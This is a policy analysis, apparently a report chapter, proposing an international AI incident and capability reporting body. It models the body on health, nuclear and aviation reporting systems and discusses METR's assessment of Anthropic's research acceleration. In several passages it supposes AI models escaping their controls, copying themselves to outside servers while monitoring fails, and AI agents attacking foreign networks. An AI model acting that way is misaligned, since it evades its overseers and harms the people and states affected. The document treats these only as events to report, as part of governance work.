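The International Health Regulations bind almost every country in the world. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, administers them. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the latest text, under which a report of an outbreak follows these steps:

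1. The government assesses the event with a standard decision tool. If it may be an international emergency, the national focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment.
2. If WHO learns of such an event in another way, for example from a news report, it must ask the government to verify it. The government has 24 hours to reply with the information it has.
3. WHO offers to help assess the risk. If the government declines and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.
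4. WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is an international emergency. If the government disagrees, a committee of experts advises, but the government has no veto.

Governments get some confidentiality in return. WHO generally may not share a government's own notification with other countries until certain conditions apply, such as confirmed international spread or evidence that the country cannot contain the disease. It must consult the government before releasing the notification but does not need its consent. This protection does not cover what WHO learns from unofficial sources, so a government has a reason to report before somebody else does.

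A government that finds an infected traveller from abroad must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, so the country where an outbreak began is not the only official source. An AI body could use the same rule. If an American company's model damaged a network in Germany, the German government could report it without waiting for Washington.

COVID-19 was the hardest test of these rules. On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website, and WHO's media-monitoring system picked up a separate report. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January. They replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit, and WHO alerted other governments two days later.

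The unofficial sources had therefore worked within a day, but they revealed only that an outbreak existed. WHO still needed China to explain what was causing it and how it spread. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by early January, but no sequence became public until 11 January. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January, and Chinese officials confirmed a week later that people were infecting each other. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, a month after the first signal.

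An AI body might be in the same position after a cyberattack by an AI agent. The victim could report the break-in at once, but only the developer could explain why the agent had done it and whether other copies of the model would do the same.

The 24-hour notification period starts only when the government has assessed the event, so officials who take a week over the assessment can still notify on time. India, the United States and New Zealand proposed amendments that would limit the assessment to 48 hours, and Russia and Malaysia proposed a similar limit (WHO, 2023). The amendments that governments adopted in June 2024 contain no such limit.

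### The amendments and the states that refused them

Berman (2024) traces the reform to weaknesses that COVID-19 exposed in the international legal system. The United States began the process in January 2022 with a broad package of proposals. Governments eventually submitted more than 300 proposals but adopted far fewer. The new text creates a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and requires each country to name an authority to coordinate its compliance. It also says that WHO "should", rather than "may", share information when a government refuses help. Governments set up a committee to discuss how countries are carrying out the rules, but rejected a stronger body to check compliance.

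The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, argued that they gave WHO no new powers. The American government disagreed and rejected them, presenting this as a defence of its sovereignty (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025). South Centre's reading of the text is better, because WHO's recommendations remain non-binding and the Director-General could already declare an emergency over a government's objection.

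Ten other states rejected the amendments. Seven of the eleven, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, said they needed approval from their parliaments and intend to withdraw their rejections once they have it. The objections of Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States look more political and could last longer. States that reject an amendment remain bound by the older version, which has the same 24-hour reporting duty. The United States also left WHO in January 2026.

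The new rules nonetheless bind many states because the regulations reverse the usual procedure for treaties. A change binds every member that does not object by a deadline, which was ten months for the 2024 amendments, so indifferent or busy governments end up inside the system. But the procedure cannot hold a state that is determined to stay out, and the United States, which did stay out, is home to most of the leading AI developers. American policy also reversed completely within four years, so an AI agreement that depended on one administration's support could lose it at the next election.

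### Nuclear power: reporting among rivals

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It requires a state to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", and then to supply details such as the cause, the quantity of material released and the weather. The IAEA passes the alert on, and each member keeps a contact point open at all hours.

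The duty covers any reactor, with no exception for military ones, but the convention's list of facilities does not mention nuclear weapons. More importantly, the duty applies only to accidents whose radiation may cross a border and affect another country's safety. States "may" report other accidents but don't have to. They can also give technical details in confidence, which limits how recipients may use them.

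In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, an artificial radioactive substance, but no government notified the IAEA of a release under the convention. Dozens of European scientists later traced it to the southern Urals and identified Russia's Mayak nuclear complex as the most likely source, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. Russia could also argue that the convention did not apply, because the radiation that reached Europe was too weak to endanger health.

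A threshold based on cross-border harm would leave a similar gap in AI. A developer that lost control of a model for a day without harming anybody abroad would not have to report it. The radiation in the ruthenium case also left a physical trace in other countries, an advantage that AI lacks.

Near misses and smaller failures go to a separate system, now called the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, set it up in 1978, and the IAEA opened it in 1983 to all its members with nuclear power programmes. A country reports an event, analyses the cause and describes the repair, so that operators of similar plants can check theirs. According to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*, 37 countries took part in 2022, and two sister systems cover research reactors and plants that make or process nuclear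 fuel.

The nuclear Incident Reporting System includes several pairs of hostile states. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) lists the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan among the participants. Restricted access probably helps these states take part. Bilic Zabric and Zahradka's *International Reporting System for Operating Experience* describes the reports as intended for organisations that work in the nuclear industry, such as regulators, plant operators, manufacturers and universities. The public sees only general lessons, so an engineer in Pakistan can learn from a fault at an Indian plant without the press reporting it.

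Participation does not show how much countries disclose. They sent in 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, an average of about two a year per country, or roughly one a year for every five or six of the some 450 reactors operating worldwide. The system is meant for events with lessons for other countries, so a low number does not prove concealment, but outsiders cannot tell how many such events went unreported.

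NEA and IAEA also found that events similar to those of earlier years kept recurring, and concluded that plants had not always applied the lessons effectively. This is a version of the warning-response gap, in an industry with strong regulators and a forty-year-old reporting system. Countries still use the system to compare cases in person. At a meeting in autumn 2025, delegates gave more than 20 presentations on recent events, and 23 countries attended the week's discussions, according to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems*.

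The nuclear precedent is encouraging for cooperation between the United States and China, but American and Chinese AI developers compete for customers, unlike nuclear power stations in the two countries, and both governments treat AI as a source of military strength. A report on how a model escaped its controls may also describe an ability that other states want, while a report on a faulty pump reveals little.

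### Aviation: investigation without blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization, another UN agency, sets international rules on air accidents. Annex 13 to its founding convention makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and excludes assigning blame or liability. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it may each send a representative. Under an AI equivalent, the country where the harm occurred would lead the investigation, and the country where the developer is based would have a right to take part.

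The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX tested these rules on a powerful company. The first plane crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. A month later, Indonesian investigators, with American participation, published preliminary findings that a faulty sensor had accompanied repeated automatic nose-down commands. Airlines kept flying the model. A second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day and many other countries followed. The United States, where Boeing is based and whose regulator had certified the plane, waited until 13 March.

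The shared findings did not prevent the second crash, but other governments knew enough to act without American permission. The delay also shows that a government may hesitate to act on bad news about one of its companies even when nobody accuses the government of causing the accident.

The same rules worked much worse when the state itself was responsible. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied shooting it down for three days. Because the plane crashed in Iran, Iran led the investigation into its own armed forces. Its 2021 final report blamed a mistake by the missile operators, and Ukraine and Canada objected that it did not properly explain how the mistake had happened. An AI body that copied this rule without an exception would put governments in charge of investigating their own military systems.

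Aviation also has confidential reports from individuals. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, has NASA run the system, and NASA has no power to punish the people who report. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to impose penalties. This is the clearest model of non-punitive reporting, in which a report cannot be used against whoever made it. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim.

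American railways copied the design with little success. NASA runs their system too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A trustworthy recipient is therefore not enough if employers see no benefit. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join. These companies compete intensely, are reluctant to share technical information and have almost no trade unions, whereas unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes.

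### Wei and Heim's study of nine industries

The railway comparison comes from a wider study of how to design incident reporting. Wei and Heim began with 22 industries in which failures can be dangerous. They kept those with well-documented public information, at least two kinds of reporter, and systems meant for more than emergency response. Nine remained: nuclear power, civil aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They then described reporting systems along seven dimensions:

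- the policy goal, which is either to learn from incidents or to hold somebody accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether the incidents concern safety, people's rights or security;
- how far a danger has developed, from a hazard inside a system to a near miss to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or anonymous;
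- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, investigating or imposing a penalty.

Their main finding is that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability. A company that expects a fine will tell the regulator as little as it can. Countries can run separate systems for the two goals, as American aviation does. Regulators usually handle the mandatory reports, while other agencies collect the voluntary ones. The classification contains four systems in which governments report to an international body, three for nuclear facilities and one for aviation. All four are meant for learning, and none leads to penalties. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they are consistent with the experience of ECOWAS, which lost three members after imposing sanctions.

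Vague definitions let companies avoid reporting. American car makers used unclear rules to deny that faults were safety defects, and one later recalled cars for a fault it had denied was a defect. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

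Mandatory duties usually cover serious harm, while voluntary systems collect most near misses. Voluntary reports matter because only a small share of recorded incidents cause harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody. Collecting reports from several kinds of people also gives a fuller picture. Air traffic staff supplied only 7% of the FAA's reports of collisions with wildlife, but they added details to another 7% that others had submitted.

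The IAEA generally expects a country to have a national reporting system before it joins the IRS. This rule improves the quality of reports, but an international AI body that adopted it would exclude the eight jurisdictions in the *Mapping* study that have no duty to report serious general-purpose AI incidents.

The study has limits as a guide to international design. It draws mainly on American practice, and Wei and Heim did not test whether the benefits of reporting outweigh its burdens. They also chose industries whose systems were already robust, so their sample is less useful for understanding why reporting fails to become established elsewhere. Their focus on safety and rights leaves out security incidents, which they warn may need different procedures and which McGregor recommends starting with.

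### Which lessons from conflict warning survive?

The central bargain still applies to AI. Governments in Africa accepted monitoring in return for control over a later step, and the health, nuclear and aviation systems rest on similar terms. WHO can declare an emergency but cannot order a country to close a market. The nuclear system, IRS, collects reports of faults but does not impose penalties. A reporting body for AI could probably ask for fast and detailed reports if it left penalties to national authorities.

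The lesson about open sources applies only partly to AI, because news reports cover so little of what happens in laboratories. An AI body would have to rely more on victims, outside researchers, company employees and the governments of countries where harm occurs. Even these sources may reveal only that something has happened, as in Wuhan.

Agreeing on triggers in advance matters more for AI than for conflict. ECOWAS had weeks to negotiate with Yahya Jammeh, while a faulty model could cause damage before a council met. The 24-hour rule is a better starting point than the African councils' calendars, provided the 24 hours begin when officials first learn of an event and not when they finish assessing it.

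CEWARN's way of building trust transfers badly to AI because countries that build frontier models and countries that only use them have no equally shared problem to start from. Security holes in widely used software come closest, but states with frontier developers would still need another reason to report failures that only they can see.

The warnings about funding and withdrawal apply fully to an AI body, because none of the four differences makes it less dependent on its largest members. The American departure from WHO was a far greater loss than Eritrea's departure from IGAD.

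## Would states accept reports on AI capabilities as well as incidents?

The reporting systems for disease, reactors and aircraft deal mainly with things that have already gone wrong. A capability report may concern an unreleased model that has harmed nobody. Governments would probably accept such reports only if they alerted other countries to a danger without revealing how the model worked or how far ahead its developer was.

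### What would a capability report contain?

A capability report would mainly contain test results on dangerous tasks, such as how often a model can break into a defended network without help, or how far it can guide a novice towards making a biological weapon. A fuller report would also estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. If models do more of the work of building new models, capabilities could rise faster than companies and governments can prepare for them. The report would have to cover unreleased models too, because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

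The US government has already received one report on AI capabilities. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December American agencies urged a faster move to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics. Three days later the companies confirmed that the warning referred to their findings. They did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

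A foreign official who read the public statements would know to replace old encryption, but not which systems to replace first.

### Why is a capability report more sensitive?

A capability report shows how strong a country's developers are. An estimate of how fast an American company is improving its models would help Chinese officials judge the size of the American lead, and a similar estimate for a Chinese company would help American officials do the same. A report that a chatbot has harmed a user reveals nothing comparable.

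A report on an AI capability may also help rivals catch up. The encryption weaknesses have always existed, so a foreign laboratory that learned where to look might find them itself. A company can publish a finding in full when nobody can use it yet. Anthropic was much more open about another discovery, a new way for its unreleased models to attack the mathematics behind the newer standards. It published papers on that attack, which experts said needed an impractical amount of computing power (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

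The danger is also hard to judge before it has caused any harm. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, called the encryption discoveries a significant threat. The same day, a joint statement from the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, since a weakness may be serious before anyone can exploit it, but outsiders had no evidence to settle the question. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) had reported on 29 November that cryptographers had formed a group to assess such discoveries, amid online rumours and with no public evidence of a practical break.

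Strong test results can also cost a developer money. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials judged its capabilities similar. A company that expects this treatment has a reason to test less thoroughly or report later.

### What do developers disclose today?

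The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would lead them to take extra precautions. When they release a model, they also publish a system card describing the tests run on it. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, so the Office already receives some capability reports, under confidentiality rules that limit what it can send abroad.

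Developers write most of these documents about themselves. METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test unreleased internal models and see their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and approved which of its non-public evidence METR could publish.

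Government institutes have similar access, but usually because the developer agrees to it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined a proposal to make testing by the US institute, CAISI, compulsory before a release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked the release, and the developer could have gone ahead if the tests overran a deadline. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

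### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public capability report so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the speedup is due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free.

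Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. METR learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

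Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks:

- Anthropic's scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).
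- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that the estimate was uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An engineer can write an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run.

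Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That evidence would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

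METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

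McCandlish's reason is believable, since a tested account of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to any competitor. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

The access still revealed how close Anthropic thought it was to doubling its research speed with AI, which the public could not have known. In its August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated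 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR had no power to compel this statement, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the review prompted it.

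### Should disclosure be compulsory?

METR was at Anthropic by invitation, so the company could set the terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed making outside scrutiny compulsory. In June 2026 the company published a framework that would require large developers to issue a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, it also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

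Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November. The essay outlines a law with five elements:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from taking over its own development. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.
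5. The government would help control the pace of the most advanced AI, with authority to block training or releases.

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

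More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had made a related request in July, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that no company or country can slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. The letter did not describe the tools in detail, but any agreement to control the pace would need some form of capability reporting, since no government would hold back its own companies without evidence that others were doing the same.

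David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models businesses use.

Anthropic's June proposal partly answers this. It would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). A start-up would normally be exempt. But safety advocates point out that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and modify them. If lawmakers lowered the limits to cover these models, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

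Other critics think the plans are too weak. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) rejected a comparison Amodei had made in an earlier essay between METR's monitoring and bank supervision. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such backing. Karpf also noted that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay its stock-market listing. The point about penalties applies well to the assessment of Anthropic, in which METR could report a disagreement but could not order the company to release the evidence or change anything.

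### Four ways to report one test result

A government that refuses to share full test results might still share something less. Suppose that a developer sets an unreleased model 50 exercises, each of which requires it to break into a copy of a well-defended company network without human help. The model succeeds in 31 of them, or 62%. Governments have agreed in advance that 50% is the level at which they want to know. The developer's government could report the result in any of four forms:

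| Form | What other governments receive | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Full results | "31 of 50", with the model's name, the methods it used and a record of each attempt | Almost nothing |
| Threshold crossed or not | "Above 50%" | The score, the methods and the rate of improvement |
| Range | "Between 50% and 75%" | The exact score, the methods and small improvements |
| Inspection without copies | A statement by inspectors who studied the records on site that the result is sound | The evidence, from everyone except the inspectors |

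With the full results, engineers elsewhere could repeat the test and repair the weaknesses the model exploited. But the records of 31 successful break-ins would also help attackers. A government could leave those records out, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their encryption findings, but then nobody else could check the claim.

Reporting only "above 50%" reveals the least and is the easiest for officials to act on, but it makes the result look more certain than it is. If the exercises are a fair sample of such networks, 31 successes out of 50 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 74%. If the model had succeeded 24 times, other governments would have heard only that it was below the threshold, although it might have been almost as dangerous. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" had the same defect. It was a defensible summary, but readers could not tell from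 it that the company's own estimate was just below the line.

Reporting a range of 50% to 75% is more honest, because it nearly matches the statistical uncertainty. METR's public estimates took a similar form, and readers could see that the acceleration was probably substantial without learning what had caused it. However, fixed bands can hide steady progress. If the developer's next model succeeded in 37 exercises, or 74%, the report to other governments would not change, but one more success would move the model into the next band.

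Inspection lets someone outside the company see the evidence. In the example, inspectors might read the records at the developer's office, watch the model attempt five of the exercises again, and leave without copies. Everyone else would have to trust their judgment, as METR's readers do. This would be harder between governments than it was between METR and Anthropic, because inspectors remember what they have read. The United States and China would each be unlikely to admit the other's officials. Both might prefer inspectors from a third country, or let national institutes inspect at home and exchange only the conclusions.

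Governments could also combine reports with inspections. An inspector could confirm that a reported score of "above 50%" was true, or that a developer had not reported a score of 48% in a way that hid a stronger model. This would leave developers much less freedom to choose a convenient description, without sending the records abroad.

### What might the United States and China agree to?

The United States and China have begun with incidents. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House in September to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. The hotline would help if a model escaped its controls and damaged networks in both countries, but neither side would learn from it what the other's unreleased models could do.

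The signatories of the September call proposed an institution that would need only the second form in the table, a notice that a model had crossed a threshold, but the two governments with the most to report did not sign.

Voluntary reports would probably come from the governments with the least to hide, as happened when the African Union offered its members assessments of their vulnerability to conflict and only three accepted.

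The encryption case suggests that states would agree most easily to share warnings when there is a defence everyone can adopt. American agencies could warn the whole world because they could recommend such a defence without explaining the weakness. The United States also wanted other countries to act because American companies and officials exchange data with them every day. The same approach could work for a model that was unusually good at breaking into a common type of software.

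A government that learned an American company was improving its models twice as fast as before could not install a software update to protect itself. It might instead spend more to catch up, or press Washington to slow the company down. Washington would therefore have little reason to share such figures unless Beijing shared its own and let someone check them.

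## Which design rules follow for an AI reporting body?

The record of the conflict, health, nuclear and aviation systems supports eight design rules for an AI reporting body. Its founders would also have to decide who pays, what legal form it takes and which states join first. Every rule has a drawback. Some limit the body's information or reach, and others take away a government's means of stopping a warning, which makes that government less likely to sign.

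### Begin with a few cross-border events that every member wants reported

The first list of reportable events could be as short as three: the theft of a powerful model's weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, and an attack by AI agents on another country's computer networks. Network attacks are the closest AI equivalent to cattle raids, a problem all of CEWARN's members shared. Any state can be a victim, so a country with no frontier developer would still have something to report.

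Research on talks between the United States and China supports a narrow start. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Godek and Elmgren found that the two governments can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit talks to shared technical risks, such as cyber threats and weapons-related misuse, and leave out export controls.

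The first list would leave out some harms that AI already causes, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage suicide. Adding them could take years, since CEWARN's members took ten years to widen their own list. Weight theft and loss of control are failures inside laboratories, which governments are least willing to report, so including them would help answer critics who say the founders picked easy cases. Members without frontier developers would have good reason to insist on both.

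### Write into the founding text how the scope can grow

IGAD widened CEWARN's work without amending the protocol. An AI body's founding text could instead name the next two stages, near misses and then capability reports, and set a date for deciding on each. Members could adopt a stage by a two-thirds vote, and it would then bind every member that did not object within ten months. Amendments to the health regulations already bind states that do not object in time.

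The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which draws on expert discussions, gives a reason for this order. Red lines set out in theory which risks are unacceptable, and incident monitoring supplies the evidence needed to refine and enforce them. A body with three years of incident reports would know more about which capabilities need a threshold.

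Cautious governments may refuse to sign a text that sets out its later stages in advance. A state can also opt out of each new stage, as eleven did with the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. Opting out would still do less damage than a mandate that can't be expanded, because the objector stays bound by the earlier rules while the other states adopt the new ones. If the objector is the United States or China, however, the new stage will miss many of the events it was meant to cover.

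### Fix triggers and deadlines in advance

Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed triggers so far, based on the law as it stood in April 2026. The triggers are meant to bring in other governments only where a national response would fall short. Gomez and colleagues compared escalation rules from fields such as public health, nuclear safety and finance with the EU's AI Act and California's law. They started with 27 candidate dimensions, kept those that recurred across several sources, and tested the result on ten incidents and variations of them.

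An assessor works through eight questions:

1. Was AI a cause? If the answer is uncertain, the case stays open while someone investigates.
2. Does the law exclude this kind of system, as the EU's does for military AI? The researchers add no exclusions of their own but follow existing ones.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that the theft is contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down a system? One "yes" means immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
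4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? The assessor looks back about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. Related incidents count as one.
5. Has any category of harm reached "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two levels of a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading so that another country must help to contain it? If so, escalate.
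7. Has irreversible harm in one country affected others? If so, escalate.
8. Did someone narrowly avert a severe harm whose cause could also affect other developers or countries? If so, send an alert. Otherwise, discard the case.

The third question would improve most on current law. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that a developer may see a theft of weights but is unlikely to see what the thieves do with them. A law that requires a report only after confirmed harm, as California's ordinarily does for stolen weights, may therefore bring the report too late to intervene. The health regulations avoid this problem by requiring governments to report certain diseases, such as smallpox, from the first case.

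Other parts need more work. The longer version of the framework escalates severe harm in a single country, but the shorter version also requires the harm to spread across borders, which fits the stated purpose better. The severity scale also did not work well for the mass production of sexual deepfakes or for psychological harm from chatbots. Neither reached "severe" in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions, although both scored "substantial" in several. The researchers escalated both after pooling related cases, so the outcome depended partly on judgement. They also discarded the case with the highest estimated severity, the Israeli army's use of AI to select targets, because of the military exclusion.

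Continuing harms are a further problem because they would trigger alerts constantly. By OpenAI's own figures, around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. An AI reporting body would likewise escalate when the rate of harm changed abnormally.

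Triggers also need deadlines. A reasonable rule would give a government 24 hours to report an event after any of its officials learns of it, and give the secretariat another 24 to warn members. The resulting notices would be hurried and sometimes mistaken. Governments could fairly object that a false alarm about a listed company might move its share price before anyone had checked the facts. Keeping the first notice short, confidential and open to correction would limit the damage. The EU's code of practice already uses a quick first report followed by a fuller one.

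### Accept reports from companies, researchers and open sources

If governments are the only source, a government can end a case by keeping quiet. In the American aviation system that Wei and Heim studied, one main channel supplied most reports of collisions with wildlife, but at least ten others contributed. Together, the channels captured an estimated 91% of collisions. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary schemes for different groups of staff. In a study of an emergency room, clinicians identified most new incidents, but patients and families reported some.

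Some AI incidents leave no trace at the developer. Gomez and Machado found that intelligence services and investigative journalists had detected certain state-run influence campaigns that produced no signal in any developer's systems.

Open channels cost money, because staff must sift out reports that are wrong, malicious or planted by a competitor. Governments may also refuse to join a body that takes accusations from their own citizens. The World Health Organization has the best available answer to this problem. It asks the government about an unofficial report, so the government gets the first chance to explain but cannot suppress the report.

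### Give states a right of reply but no veto

An AI body should follow Max van der Stoel's practice of letting ministers answer his letters but not edit them. It could give a government two days to comment on an analysis, or a few hours if the danger is urgent, and attach the reply.

A government that cannot stop the body from issuing a report may stop sending it information. The founders could reduce this risk by letting the sender decide which details to keep secret, while letting no one block the warning itself. For example, if Japan told the body that attackers had found a way around a popular model's safeguards, the secretariat could name the model and advise hospitals to restrict its access to patient records until the developer repaired it. Japan could keep the method secret for as long as it liked.

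Some governments will probably still withhold events that only they know about. A veto would lose even more information, because it would also let a government suppress what other people had reported. Governments accepted a similar limit in the health regulations, which list the conditions for releasing a notification without the sender's consent. An AI body's founding text should list its conditions just as precisely.

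### Keep facts apart from blame

An AI reporting body should establish facts and leave questions of fault to courts or regulators. For example, it could find that a model copied itself to an outside server on 3 March and that its monitoring software had failed the day before, but it would not decide whether the company was negligent. The international nuclear and aviation systems already divide the work this way, and ECOWAS's experience with sanctions is a warning against combining the two roles.

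People harmed by AI have reason to object that such a body would protect companies, unless national courts and regulators kept all their powers and could gather the same facts themselves. American law has a workable division for air accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a crash cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the families can collect their own evidence. AI companies would want similar protection for what they send, and each member would have to provide it in national law. This would reduce companies' fear of lawsuits but not remove it, because they would still worry about their internal records.

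As an exception, another country should lead the inquiry if a state's own armed forces or security service ran the system, to avoid a repeat of Iran's investigation of the airliner that its own missiles shot down.

### Keep reports confidential at first and publish on a timetable

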